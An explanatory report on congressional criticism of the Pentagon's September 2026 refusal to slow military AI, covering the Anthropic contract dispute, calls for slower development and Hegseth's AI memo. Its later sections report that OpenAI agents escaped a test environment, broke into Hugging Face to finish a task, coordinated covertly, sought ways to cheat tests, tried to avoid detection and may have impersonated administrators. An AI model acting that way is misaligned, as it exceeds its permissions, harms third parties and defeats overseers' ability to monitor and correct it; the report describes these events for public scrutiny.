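# Congressional criticism of the Pentagon's refusal to slow military AI, September 2026

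## What led to the dispute, and what "slowing down" could mean

In September 2026, senior officials at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) refused to slow the military's work on artificial intelligence (AI), and members of Congress objected. The heads of several leading AI companies had just called for slower development of the most capable AI systems. The officials replied that the United States is in a race with its rivals, especially China, and Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, said it was a race the country cannot lose. President Donald Trump, whose administration calls the department the Department of War, sided with the officials. By September 17, the critics in Congress included Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek,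 hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), a summary of a Politico report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava.

In September 2026, critics used the word "slow" for several different demands, and some critics were not talking about the military. The events of the preceding months help to distinguish these demands.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon had rejected a pause before. In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. That May, John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, said "No" to people who favored "taking a knee for six months," as Demarest reported in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023).

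By 2026, moving quickly on AI was official Pentagon policy. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo directing the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" war-fighting institution (The Nation, 2026). In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) notes that the phrase "AI arms race" appears on page five, under a heading about system architecture, as a premise without supporting argument.

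Within two months Hegseth was threatening the Pentagon's main AI supplier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and wanted limits on what the military did with its products. Pentagon officials, the only source for the figure, say the company began with 25 pages of restrictions. By February two were left. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Hegseth at a meeting that the company would supply nothing without assurances that the military would not use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons outside human control. Hegseth answered that Raytheon does not dictate how the government uses its missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprint of New York Times reporting, gives the fullest account of the meeting.

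Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday in late February to let the military use Claude as it saw fit. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label that in effect blacklists a company. The Pentagon could also invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to tailor its model to military needs. The two threats seem inconsistent because together they imply that the product is both a hazard and indispensable to the military.

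Several senators wanted the ultimatum withdrawn, Axios reported in *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*. The word "sophomoric" came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, who said Congress needed to weigh in on a tool that could result in mass surveillance. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, thought the deadline far too tight for a decision that also involved lethal force "without a human in the loop." Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, accused the Pentagon of trying to strong-arm Anthropic into helping it surveil US citizens, which he called unconstitutional. Tillis was the only Republican objector Axios quoted. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected a settlement and said the Pentagon had other sources if Anthropic would not go along. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said the dispute was "happening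 because Congress has not put clear limits" on AI in lethal weapons.

The two sides did not settle. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms as an infringement on the military's authority and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 in *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧* (2026). Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation on August 27. The challenge to the other went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which had not ruled when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, discussed the case on September 10. Michael said that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had by then moved off Anthropic's products, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects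 Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a reprint from Bloomberg.

The military's break with Anthropic was inconsistent. In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1, but within a month it told them to stand by instead. The National Security Agency, which does the military's codebreaking and much of its network defense, kept experimenting with Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A recently departed senior official told the Times that ending its use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament."

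Neither side in this dispute was asking to slow military AI. Anthropic would keep supplying the military but wanted to rule out two uses. The Pentagon preferred to lose Anthropic as a supplier rather than accept those limits, although Axios reported at the time that officials worried about how losing Claude would affect them.

### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote in a post about the two companies, using the term for AI far beyond human ability. The post had more than 150 million views within days. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the safety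 work at both companies was too weak for the pressure around it, not that it was fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Pentagon officials would soon reason the same way about China.

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and leads alignment science there (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Press summaries often report this as a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years, dropping the "more than", and the usual summary attributes it to the wrong person. Népszava, for example, credits a former Anthropic employee, which would point to Coxon. Stanciuc quotes Hubinger's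 post, and Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, also attributes the figure to Hubinger.

The mix-up matters because the two men were in different positions. Coxon was a departing employee, whose alarm is easy to discount, though he told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested and had nothing to gain from talking up the company. Hubinger was describing the state of his own work, and he also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The figure is still one scientist's personal judgment, and others in the field shared the worry without adopting the number. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior people at AI developers tend to be more concerned, and Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the Commerce Department's AI center, saw a meaningful risk.

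Congress reacted within days. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," one House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Senator Kelly called on Washington to wake up, Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas mentioned legislation on catastrophic risks on television, and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked the Speaker of the House for a special session on AI. All three were reacting to the AI companies, and none of these remarks concerned the Pentagon.

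Then, on September 12, Amodei himself asked for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

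His proposal is milder than the headlines suggested. He defines "pacing" as companies taking enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. It does not require halting model training or technical progress. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

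Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because, he argues, the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. He wants a slowdown now because he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. He believes that companies could gain this time without giving up the American lead. His view of China is close to the Pentagon's. In the same essay, he warns that a "Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" and calls for continued limits on chip sales. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the warning as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Both sides in Washington want to keep the American lead, but they disagree over whether a slowdown would lose it.

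Support came quickly but varied in substance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, whose company sells Anthropic data-center capacity, wrote "Dario is right," according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Critics suspected a commercial motive. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, saw the call as an attempt to protect an early lead with rules that would hold back newer rivals, and told the companies they could slow down without anyone's permission. OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity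 concerns.

### Three demands under one word

Népszava's article is typical of how the public learned of the dispute. It opens with the Pentagon declining to slow the development of AI, including military AI, and gives Amodei's appeal as the background. It then turns to three critics in Congress. Sanders has long wanted slower development because of the jobs at stake, Blumenthal fears a runaway AI inside the Pentagon's own systems, and Jeffries wants a new law without delay. Amodei's three steps include no request for the Pentagon to slow down, and the three politicians wanted different things, but a reader could easily conclude from the article that he had made that request and they had supported it.

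Amodei and Altman use "slowing down" to mean **slower development by the companies**. The Pentagon, which is mostly a customer here, would get the next generation of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) later, as would everyone else who buys from American companies. A moratorium, a halt imposed by law, would go much further, and the bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI belongs with that stronger demand. The government can already delay a model when it wants to. In June the White House blocked two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks, using export-control law because, as Garekar notes, there was no AI safety law to use. The Times reported that the block applied to foreign citizens, including some of Anthropic's own engineers.

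"Slowing down" could mean **slower adoption by the military**. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI service, had 1.5 million users in June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and more than 2 million in a single week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). An official told the Times that the Pentagon had put a version of Google's Gemini into service four days after its commercial release. Some military leaders had doubts about this pace and wanted more care in May (Associated Press, 2026, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*), more than three months before Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown.

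The Pentagon's adoption of AI and companies' development of it can slow down independently. If the Pentagon took six months to adopt each new model instead of four days, Google would still release models on its own schedule. If the companies slowed development, the Pentagon could still deploy the models it already has to every command as fast as it liked.

Some proposals would set conditions on how the military uses AI, however fast it adopts the technology. Anthropic's two limits are of this kind. So is a human judgment requirement, under which a person must actually weigh a decision to use force, not just sign off on it. According to Népszava, Jeffries's side wants rules that would build the decisions of autonomous systems around human judgment. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asks for legal and ethical guardrails in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on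 Military Use of AI*. Michael maintains that the military must be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way."

Conditions on military AI are harder to separate from delays than their advocates suggest. A rule against surveilling Americans causes no delay. Requiring human judgment doesn't change the deployment date but can lengthen each decision to strike. Requiring the Pentagon to test a system before fielding it does delay deployment, and supporters of that rule should admit this and argue that the delay is worth it.

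The Pentagon's argument about competition with China therefore applies differently to each demand. It is directly relevant to calls for a slowdown, because Chinese companies may catch up if American ones slow down alone. But that risk does not by itself show that the Pentagon must refuse a rule against domestic surveillance.

### What Congress can do, and what binds the Pentagon

Most of what members of Congress did in 2026 has no legal force. Statements and letters put a position on record and may embarrass an official into answering. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he was "deeply disturbed" by the Anthropic ultimatum in February and called for binding rules on AI in national security, but the Pentagon went ahead.

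Hearings are stronger, since a committee can subpoena witnesses and documents. In the week of the ultimatum, three advocacy groups (the Alliance for Secure AI, Common Cause and Young Americans for Liberty) asked the committees to summon Hegseth, request documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies, and require the Pentagon to report regularly on its use of AI in classified systems (Axios, *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*). The committees could do the first two on their own authority, but a lasting duty to report needs a law. Hearings also don't always push toward caution. At one on May 19, a member wanted to learn "how we can help move even faster" (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, 2026).

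Congress also has an auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose audits can turn up facts that the Pentagon would not volunteer. In October the GAO found that the office charged since 2022 with overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon must tell Congress what it has done about the GAO's recommendations, but it does not have to follow them.

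Congress has two binding tools, spending laws and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. Under the Constitution, the government can spend only money that Congress has appropriated, so a spending law can prohibit the Pentagon from funding a given use of AI. An NDAA can require tests, forbid uses, demand reports or make human judgment a legal requirement. How binding a provision is depends on its wording. A "sense of Congress" clause only states an opinion, and the defense secretary can waive many actual requirements. Mandatory reports are also a weaker check now that, as Hale describes, Pentagon officials boast of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress.

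Congress can also use the NDAA to remove checks. The digital-rights group EFF objected that the bill for 2026 would roll back testing requirements meant to establish whether contractors' products work as promised.

Both tools suit demands about military adoption and conditions on use, because they govern what the Pentagon buys and does. Slowing the companies' development of models for everyone else would require provisions that regulate the companies themselves, whichever bill they are in. Any of these laws would need a majority in both chambers. President Trump has taken the Pentagon's side, and if he vetoed one, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. Congress has overridden a Trump veto once, on the NDAA for fiscal year 2021.

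## How Pentagon officials answered the calls to slow down

Three Pentagon officials voiced the department's refusal on different days in September 2026. Only one of them was certainly answering the calls for companies to slow down. President Trump sided with the officials. Their position reflected a policy that Hegseth had set in January, eight months before Amodei's essay.

### The replies of September 2026

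Emil Michael spoke first, on Thursday, September 10, at a defense industry conference in Washington. Michael, a former Uber executive, is under secretary for research and engineering and chief technology officer, and he has led the push to get AI into the armed forces. "It's easy to get caught up in this sort of doom loop," he said in response to Coxon's resignation post, citing predictions that AI will put 40 percent of Americans out of work and that it will destroy humanity. He attributed the post's success to "fear of data centers, fear of change" and other fears that had come together in "one well-written tweet," Claims Journal reported.

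Amodei published his essay two days later, so Michael cannot have been rejecting it. He also did not mention China in the remarks Bloomberg quoted. He talked about why people are afraid. That may well explain how a post gets 150 million views, but it has no bearing on whether Coxon was right. Coxon had made a fairly specific prediction, that there "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything," and Michael did not respond to it in the quoted remarks.

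Talking to reporters later, Michael said he expected the Pentagon to move the last tenth of its classified AI work off Anthropic's products by the end of September. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that US forces use to combine intelligence and rank possible targets, had switched months earlier. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had just described Anthropic's quarrel with the administration as a "kerfuffle" that was now over. Michael was glad to hear it, but he said the Pentagon's needs differed from the rest of the government's.

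By September 15, Trump had dismissed the appeals from Altman, Amodei and Musk, according to Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026). He did so mainly because he sees leadership in AI as a contest with China and wants to keep regulation to a minimum so that the United States stays dominant, Garekar writes. Trump and his allies also called the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving.

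Trump's second reason was about safety. According to Népszava, he considers the fears unfounded because he expects people to keep control of advanced AI. Recent events had cast doubt on that prediction. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they had escaped from a closed test environment to finish a task that they could not complete within their rules.

Meink's remark was in print by September 17. Politico quoted him, and Népszava's Hungarian version keeps the sense but not the English wording. He called AI a race the country cannot lose, and said that winning it and staying ahead is probably among the most important things the United States has to do, both economically and militarily. His mention of the economy suggests that he was thinking of companies' development of AI, which Amodei wanted to slow, as well as weapons.

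Népszava places the remark after Amodei's essay but does not say where Meink was speaking or what question he was answering. He may have been speaking at Air, Space & Cyber, the annual conference of the Air & Space Forces Association, from which Williams (2026) sent a dispatch for *Defense Business Brief* on September 17. The dates fit, but that is thin evidence.

The most direct answer came from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whom Graham quoted on September 24 as saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." The official was plainly talking about the calls for slower AI development. A Department of War release names Cameron Stanley as the holder of the post in June.

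In August, a former senior official had also used the phrase unilateral disarmament for a much narrower step, taking Anthropic's Mythos model away from the National Security Agency. Disarmament described that case better, because the NSA would have lost a tool it was using. Amodei was asking companies to take longer over their next models, and the Pentagon would have kept every model already in service. The word "unilateral" is a fairer criticism, because the limits that Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to accept would not bind a Chinese company. That criticism does not apply to the understanding he also wants with authoritarian governments.

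### Hegseth's memo of January 9

Hegseth had settled the question of pace for the Pentagon in a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He opens by claiming that AI will redefine military affairs over the next decade and that this change "is a race," which he says American companies are accelerating. He believes the United States already leads and must build on its lead. He names no rival country in the unclassified text, referring only to "adversaries" and "the enemy," but there is also a classified annex.

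Hegseth ordered seven projects, each with a single accountable leader, to set the pace for everyone else. Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technologists to try out new ways of using AI in combat, Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation, and Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." (A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.) Two concern intelligence, including Open Arsenal, which is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years." The last two bring AI into office work: GenAI.mil, meant for all three million civilian and military personnel, and a program to build agents for administrative tasks. By June, according to the Department of War release, GenAI.mil's users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents.

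Most of the memo consists of orders with deadlines. These are the main ones, with the dates counted from January 9:

| Order | Who must carry it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the latest AI models | Chief Digital and AI Office, with the companies | Within 30 days of each public release |
| Pick at least three more AI projects to speed up | Each military department, combatant command and defense agency | February 8 |
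| Deliver catalogs of the data they hold | Military departments and other components | February 8 |
| Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | Chief Digital and AI Office | April 9 |
| Put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | July 8 |
| Give a first demonstration of each of the seven projects | Project leaders, with the units that will use them | July 9 |

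Hegseth was just as impatient in public. In a January speech, he said, "Data hoarding is now a national security risk," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

Under the heading "Speed Wins," Hegseth writes that the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." the statement that matters most for the September dispute.

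He does not say what he means by alignment. If he used the word as Hubinger and other AI researchers do, he had decided to accept AI that sometimes doesn't do what its users want in order to have it sooner. But elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for agreement with a policy, so he may have meant that offices should go ahead before everyone agrees. The first reading seems likelier, because disagreement among offices is a nuisance, not a risk that anyone would weigh against losing an arms race. The text does not settle which he meant, though, so critics who quote the line as an admission about unsafe AI may be misreading it.

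On either reading, Hegseth ranks the two risks without arguing for the ranking. He estimates neither risk and describes no circumstances in which he would reverse their order. His sentence covers both a chatbot that drafts memos and an agent that helps choose targets, but it is unclear whether he would say the same about each. His reporting rules also favor speed. The Chief Digital and AI Office must report every month on how fast the seven projects deploy their systems. It must also measure how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help the mission, but Hegseth does not ask for a count of errors or failures.

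Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes security authorizations, contracting, hiring, limits on data sharing, and "test and evaluation and certification," which is how the military finds out whether a system works. He tells officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war." To clear the blockers, he ordered Michael's office to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

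The board can waive the Pentagon's own testing rules, but not those that Congress wrote into the NDAA. So even if an official assures members of Congress that internal rules already require testing, the board could later waive those rules.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation roughly in half and gave it seven days to make the change. The office independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. According to an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, it has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

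In his memo, Hegseth discusses "Responsible AI" under a heading that replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism." The passage is mostly about politics and contracts. He wants models free of what he calls ideological tuning and of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. He does not mention accidents or human control there, and the word "safety" does not appear anywhere in the memo.

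The contract language he ordered in that passage led to the dispute with Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026), Amodei refused a clause permitting all lawful uses because US law permits domestic surveillance, one of the two uses he wanted to rule out. The outlet had published the two sides' negotiation emails in July. When Michael insisted on "all lawful purposes" in September, he was repeating an order given eight months earlier.

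### How far the memo rules out a slowdown

Hegseth tied the Pentagon's pace to that of the American AI industry. The 30 days in his rule start when a company releases a model, and the rule sets no schedule for releases. Michael described the same aim in January, promising to "match the velocity of America's AI industry," as reported in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If companies released new models less often, the Pentagon could still follow the rule and would have fewer updates to install.

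The memo's orders therefore forbid the military to delay adopting AI, but they do not require the companies to develop it at any particular speed. An official who cites the race as a reason for companies not to slow down may have a good argument, but it goes beyond what Hegseth ordered. It rests on his broader premise that the military must stay ahead of its adversaries. The memo does not address whether the United States would lose that lead if the companies slowed down, which depends on China's progress.

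Meink had committed to the policy well before his remark to Politico. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites Hegseth's strategy as part of its authority. In its opening letter, Meink tells leaders to "dismantle barriers" and calls successful execution of the Air Force strategy "not optional."

On February 11, a month after the memo, military officials said the services that had to carry out these orders were struggling to balance speed with safety while also dealing with security, governance and staffing (MeriTalk, 2026). The military leaders whom the Associated Press found urging caution in May were worried about how fast the military itself was adopting AI. The risk of rivals overtaking American companies would not have addressed that concern.

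### Arguing against limits in Congress

Pentagon officials were resisting limits from Congress months before Coxon resigned. Hegseth testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on April 30, when some Democrats were complaining that the military was ignoring guardrails in its hurry. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) quotes him saying "We absolutely have to stay ahead" and pointing to AI's advantage in "targeting cycles," among other things. His answer explains why the military wants AI for targeting, but not what limits there would be on its use, which is what the Democrats wanted to know.

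In June, Michael objected to restrictions on data centers and the use of AI that the House was considering as part of its defense appropriations bill, the yearly measure that funds the Pentagon. He asked Congress to move away from them, arguing that they would hold back modernization and innovation. The Pentagon also warned that they could discourage private companies from working with the military. This account comes from the Association of Defense Communities' *Congressional Restrictions Would Limit AI Development, Pentagon Claims* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site Crypto Briefing. It does not give the bill's wording, so it is hard to judge how strict the restrictions were.

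Some of the provisions would have limited imports of technology and resources from China, Russia and Iran. Michael complained that these limits would hurt the supply chain when production was already expensive. He may have been right about the cost, but a member of Congress could have defended the limits with the Pentagon's own argument about competition, as a way to depend less on China. Here the Pentagon put speed and cost first, although the faster option is not always the better one for competing with China.

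By August, a few weeks before the September exchange, Pentagon officials were facing the opposite criticism, that the military was not agile enough with Anthropic under a ban. They denied this and told the Times that the military still had immediate access to the most advanced AI systems in the world. As proof, they pointed to the four-day rollout of a Gemini model, boasting of the speed that worried their other critics. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the story (2026), more than 1,300 AI workers had by then called for the country to slow development.

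### The same answer in 2023

The Pentagon's refusal to slow down predates the Trump administration's AI policy. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, rejected the idea on May 24, 2023, at the GEOINT Symposium, a conference on geospatial intelligence in St. Louis. He was responding to the open letter of that March, whose signers included Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They wanted work on powerful AI to proceed only when its developers were confident that the effects would be positive and manageable. Sherman answered "No," and added, "Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community." He thought a pause risked handing supremacy in AI to China or Russia.

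The signers had asked AI companies, not the Department of Defense, to pause. The GAO had counted at least 685 AI projects at the Pentagon in early 2021, including some for navigation and targeting on a future Army fighting vehicle. Few if any of the 685 depended on a company training a larger chatbot in the summer of 2023. Sherman treated a request for companies to develop AI more slowly as a request for the military to adopt it more slowly. The two were easier to confuse in September 2026, because the Pentagon was by then running the companies' frontier models itself.

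Demarest also recorded Sherman saying that the United States took pride in being "responsible in how we apply AI and develop it," in contrast to China and Russia, and that it could gain its advantage "correctly with our democratic values." Sherman attached no test or rule to this general assurance. In Hegseth's memo, responsible AI has become a matter of removing ideology and restrictions from the models.

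### Which officials addressed safety

Michael said more about safety than any other Pentagon official who spoke in 2026, and in June he had taken the danger more seriously than his "doom loop" remark suggests. At a Washington Post event on June 4, he said he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and that companies had a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful about what they're doing." Two days earlier, the White House had issued an order setting up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, according to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*.

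Three months later, Coxon warned of systems that could hack anything, and Michael told an audience not to get caught up in fear. Michael seems to think the danger is real but manageable, which would make the two positions compatible. In the September speech, he said the free market, industry collaboration and engagement with the government could mitigate harms of the kind Coxon described.

The free market is the weak point in Michael's answer, because he offered competition as a remedy for a problem that Coxon had said it caused. Collaboration across the industry is a better answer and is close to what Amodei proposed two days later.

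Trump also addressed safety, giving an assurance that people will stay in control. As quoted in the press, Hegseth's testimony, Meink's remark and the AI officer's line about disarmament were only about competition. This judgment rests on a few sentences from each, and longer transcripts might show more attention to safety. That caveat does not apply to Hegseth, who had six pages in January to explain how the Pentagon would guard against AI that fails or misbehaves, and instead listed testing as an obstacle.

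Michael's remedies also rely on companies to be careful with their models and on the market and the government to deal with what goes wrong. In the remarks reporters quoted in September, neither he nor any other Pentagon official described a check that the Pentagon itself carries out before using a new model.

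## Senator Blumenthal's charge that the Pentagon has not assessed the risk

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, complained about this missing check and criticized the Pentagon more directly than any other critic in the September reporting. He said a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages computer systems is as real a possibility for the Pentagon as for any other organization. He also said the Pentagon can be very good at assessing risks but has so far avoided its responsibility to assess this one. He wanted an assessment and did not ask for either kind of slowdown in these remarks.

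Népszava printed the remarks in Hungarian and named no source for them, so Blumenthal's exact wording is uncertain. The first claim could mean either that someone else's AI agents might break into the Pentagon or that the Pentagon's own agents might get out of control. Népszava's reporter had the second meaning in mind and mentioned Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. The military already defends its networks against intruders, but finding out whether its own agents will stay within their limits requires testing them.

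Népszava reports no answer from the Pentagon to Blumenthal. The closest thing to one is Michael's statement in June, reported by Stassis, that companies have a responsibility to be careful with their models. That is true, but it puts the responsibility on the companies, which is close to Blumenthal's complaint.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Blumenthal drew on the July break-in at Hugging Face, which runs an online library where AI developers store and share datasets and experimental models. According to Népszava, the OpenAI agents that had escaped from their test environment used what they found there to finish their assigned task. The press had already reported the break-in when OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were behind it.

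More details came out over the summer. Citing OpenAI's later disclosures and outside audits, Blumenthal says the agents set up their own message board to coordinate, and searched for weaknesses in other companies' systems and for ways to cheat on performance tests. He says they also tried to avoid detection and planned to sacrifice themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort. He is more tentative about some other claims, such as a report that the agents may have impersonated the administrators of a public website they had taken over.

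The most important point for the Pentagon is that the trouble had an ordinary start. Népszava reports that it began with a task the agents could not finish by permitted means, and no hostile order was needed.

### The letter to Sam Altman

Blumenthal wrote to Altman on September 9, according to his office's announcement, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026). He asked for records and information about what the agents had done. *美参议员就Hugging Face事件质询OpenAI*, a Chinese news flash from TMTPost, reports that he also asked about OpenAI's safeguards and operating procedures and set a deadline of September 24.

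The requests came with three accusations, all based on outside reporting and research: that OpenAI may have limited an independent audit of the incident, that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged, and that OpenAI had made changes that left its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit and more prone to deception. The last accusation is the most serious for anyone deciding whether to use such a model, because customers learn about a model's faults largely from audits.

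Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Altman on the same day as Blumenthal to open his own probe, citing "new, disturbing evidence," according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) describes the two inquiries as separate. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, also sought answers from OpenAI, according to Roman's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026).

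It is unclear whether Altman replied to Blumenthal by the deadline. Hawley said Altman declined to appear at his subcommittee's September 30 hearing on rogue AI agents. An advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California the day before the hearing, asking for a court order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

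Blumenthal's letter was about a company, and his office's summary of it does not mention the Pentagon. He used the letter to argue for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley introduced in 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying a system, and the department would collect data on how likely accidents are, including cases in which people lose control of an AI. As his office describes it, the bill puts its duties on developers. If it passed, the Pentagon might receive models that someone had already examined, but it would not have to examine any itself.

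Hawley's idea at the hearing, that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause, also concerns the developers. So does the bipartisan bill from early October that would require large AI contractors to report to the Pentagon, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Democratic lawmakers did raise a related complaint directly with defense officials, in a letter expressing concern that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, possibly leading to faulty operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

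### From a company's laboratory to military networks

The danger that someone else's agents could break into Pentagon systems is largely undisputed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from a test at another company. The Pentagon's defenses are presumably better than a software company's, but its contractors and public websites may be no better protected. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, acknowledged the threat in June when he spoke of "cyber weapons" that AI companies were releasing.

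It is harder to say whether the Pentagon's own agents could behave as OpenAI's did. The reason to think they could is that the behavior came from the models and the task. The Pentagon runs commercial frontier models, and GenAI.mil's users have deployed agents on a large scale. Even an agent doing routine administrative work can be given a task that it cannot finish within its permissions, as the agents in July were.

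The Pentagon, however, keeps its classified networks separate from the public internet, so an agent there should have no route to a site like Hugging Face. OpenAI also thought its agents were contained, but it was relying on a closed software environment, which is a weaker barrier than a separate network. Separation does less to protect what is on the agent's own network, where an agent can still open files it shouldn't or alter records that people rely on.

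Much military AI also can't run away in any meaningful sense. GAO describes Maven as software that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. Such a program can mislabel a truck, with terrible results, but it can't break into another organization's computers. Blumenthal's first claim is about agents and has little bearing on the rest of the military's AI.

A defender of the Pentagon could also argue that companies test models to find bad behavior before customers get them, and that the July test did this, although it harmed Hugging Face. But this defense depends on the company fixing what it finds and being candid about it, and Blumenthal accuses OpenAI of obstructing an audit. The Pentagon, as a customer, may not be able to check for itself. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force office told GAO that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked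 transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The letter to Altman is therefore relevant to the Pentagon as well as to OpenAI.

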